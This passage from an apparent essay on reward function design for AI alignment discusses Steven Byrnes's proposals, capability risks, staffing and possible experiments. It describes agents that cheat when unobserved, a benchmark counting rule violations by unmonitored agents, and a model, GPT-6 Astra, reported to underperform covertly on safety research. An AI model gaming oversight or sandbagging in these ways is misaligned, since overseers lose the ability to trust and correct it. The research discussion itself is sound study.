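L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂ and L₁ + L₂ > R₁ + L₂

The first inequality requires L₂ > R₂ and the second L₁ > R₁. Together they mean that keeping left throughout scores higher than keeping right throughout, although the owner likes them equally, so no four numbers will work. The designer can solve the problem by letting the robot remember which side it used last and rewarding it for using the same side again, but this changes what the robot knows as well as its reward. The same work gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task in a given environment has a suitable reward function, so designers can at least check for the problem.

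Byrnes would accept much of this, since he asks what code programmers should put in the reward function "along with training environment and other design choices". His biggest worry about copying human social instincts is that an agent may need human surroundings, including a balance of power, for as long as it runs, not just early in its development.

Reward design covers only one part of a larger problem, but so does interpretability, and nobody takes that as a reason to abolish interpretability. This objection is therefore a weak argument against studying rewards, though it is a stronger one against separating the people who study them from other researchers. Shaping an agent's motives would require varying the environment, the earlier training and the point at which learning stops, and the people who know most about those things work in existing groups.

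### Ideas for agents that nobody has built

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes says he finds neuroscience much easier than alignment. A neuroscientist has a great deal of experimental evidence and knows that an answer exists, because the brain works somehow. A researcher trying to align a kind of agent that nobody has built has neither advantage. Byrnes describes his year as slow, hard work, though he says he ended it facing different difficulties.

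A reader of *Reward Function Design* suggested using computer search to find good reward functions in simulated societies of many agents. Byrnes agreed that experiments are needed to set the strengths of different drives, because people vary in these strengths and extremes in either direction cause serious psychological trouble. He would not know how to guess the right level without data. But he thinks theory must come first, because a search is useless if every candidate is bad. He also fears that agents raised in a simulation could learn compassion for other AIs but remain indifferent to humans.

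For 2026, he planned to write pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English) for reward functions and training environments, and to work out which parts could be tested early. This seems like the right reply to the objection. A researcher can test in a small simulation whether a proposed mechanism does what its inventor expects, and many proposals would probably fail that test.

A small test cannot show that the mechanism would still work in an agent able to outwit its testers. In his lecture, Knox quotes a stronger claim from a policy proposal, that no test of a sufficiently capable long-term planning agent can be both safe and valid. The proposal would therefore bar developers from building such agents and require rigorous technical work before that rule could change. Knox presents his research on reward functions as work of this kind. If the proposal is right, there is a strong case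 against building the agents, but the early research is still worth doing.

### Could better rewards make dangerous AI arrive sooner?

Another reader admired Byrnes's account of how brains reward thoughts and wanted to see the mechanism worked out for machine learning, but warned that *Reward Function Design* had "genuine potential capability externalities". Alignment researchers use this term when safety work also makes AI more powerful. The reader did not say how this might happen, but an agent rewarded for a promising thought might learn faster, as agents do with well-chosen shaping rewards, because it doesn't have to wait for the result.

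The choice of rewards can greatly affect how fast an agent trains. When OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, it rewarded them for a mix of events that experts thought would help them win. Mathewson quotes the company's finding that an agent rewarded only for winning and losing trained about ten times more slowly.

Byrnes worries more about RL research in general. He expects that whoever works out the brain's learning algorithm will easily get it to do impressive things and make money. He guesses that perhaps a thousand times as much effort goes into making RL agents powerful as into making them safe. He thinks powerful agents still require a learning algorithm that nobody has found, but that a simple reward function would be enough once it exists. If so, research on better rewards adds little to the danger. The Dota result suggests that he may underestimate how much rewards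 help, although the slower agent still learned.

Companies have strong reasons to find rewards that speed up learning, so a few safety researchers would hardly change the pace of that work. They could make more difference by translating ideas from the brain that companies have mostly ignored. Before publishing, a researcher could ask whether a result would be useful to someone with no interest in an agent's motives, and withhold the parts that would be. Three colleagues can follow this rule, but a drawback of founding a field is that the rule is much harder to enforce when there are open workshops and students who need publications.

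### Competition for people

Safety researchers are scarce. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five large AI companies it covers, and less than 1 percent at the company with the smallest share. A new field that recruited these researchers would weaken other work, and there is little agreement about which work could be spared. Byrnes remarks that nearly everyone in AI safety, himself included, thinks many of the others are pursuing projects that would make things worse if they succeeded.

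But many suitable people work outside safety research. RL engineers already design rewards, and physiologists study the brain circuits behind hunger and thirst. Recruiting them would increase the number of safety researchers, and the work might need only a few of them. When a colleague caught a critical mistake in an early draft of Byrnes's account of social drives, Byrnes rethought and rewrote the whole thing. A research programme with one main author badly needs critics, and two or three more people could fill that role without a separate field.

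### Four ways to organise the work

More people could work on rewards under at least four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main product | Likely funders |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated field | Theory and small tests of rewards meant to shape motives | Astera and other charities, perhaps government alignment funds |
| A safety strand within RL research | Shared benchmarks and better habits among engineers | Universities, public research councils, companies' research groups |
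| Work inside post-training teams | Sounder rewards for current language models, much of it unpublished | AI companies |
| A neuroscience programme on innate drives | Data on how social motives work in animals | Medical research funders and charities |

The four are compatible, and each could begin with a project small enough to fail quickly and still be informative. None of these projects requires a new field. A dedicated field would start to become worthwhile when several groups wanted to reuse one another's results, but hardly enough people now work on Byrnes's question to form several groups.

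For those few people, the obvious first project is to test Byrnes's explanation of compassion for absent people. An agent in a simple grid world could gather food or steal it from a companion. One version of the agent would lose reward only when it saw the companion go hungry. A second would also lose reward whenever a detector responded, having learned to recognise the companion's hunger from the agent's internal activity. A third would have the same detector, but the detector would keep running without learning whenever the companion was out of sight. Byrnes's account implies that after long training only the third agent would refrain from stealing when it could not see the companion. If it stole as much as the others, the explanation would have failed in nearly the easiest setting possible. This could plausibly happen because the agent's internal activity will change as it learns, and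 a detector that has stopped learning may no longer recognise hunger from it. If the third agent did refrain, the researchers could replace the companion with one that looked different and see whether the concern carried over.

RL researchers are better placed to build a benchmark for rule-breaking. Entrants would submit reward functions for a task in which an agent can gain by breaking a rule. The organisers would control how often violations get caught and count the violations agents commit when unmonitored. They would train the agents with algorithms the entrants had not seen, to guard against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. Byrnes predicts that every behaviorist reward will teach agents to cheat when unobserved. If many such rewards didn't, even after long training, his main argument would be much weaker. Researchers at universities and companies already have the skills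 and the conference for this work, but they might drift back to working on faster learning, which is easier to measure and publish.

Post-training teams can run an experiment that outsiders cannot. OpenAI could not establish whether a faulty grader had caused GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research. To test this, the company could briefly train two copies of an early RL checkpoint, one with the faulty grader and one with a corrected grader. If the performance gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew equally in both runs, it could largely rule out that grader as the cause. Companies will fund research like this when a fault damages their products. But Byrnes doubts that they will ever be under immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research, so their teams are unlikely to take up his question unprompted.

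Neuroscientists could test the step in Byrnes's account that matters most and has the least evidence, which is that the brain stops updating its detector for other animals when none is present. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he says that his hypotheses about social instincts need experimental data, including maps of the connections between brain cells. A smaller start would be to play a tone whenever a mouse meets a familiar companion, until the cells in its hypothalamus that respond to the companion also respond to the tone. The researchers would then play the tone many times with no companion present. An ordinary learned response would fade, but this one should last much longer if Byrnes is right about this step. If it faded at the usual rate, that would count against his mechanism, at least in those cells, and anyone planning to copy it into an AI system would have reason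 to look for another.
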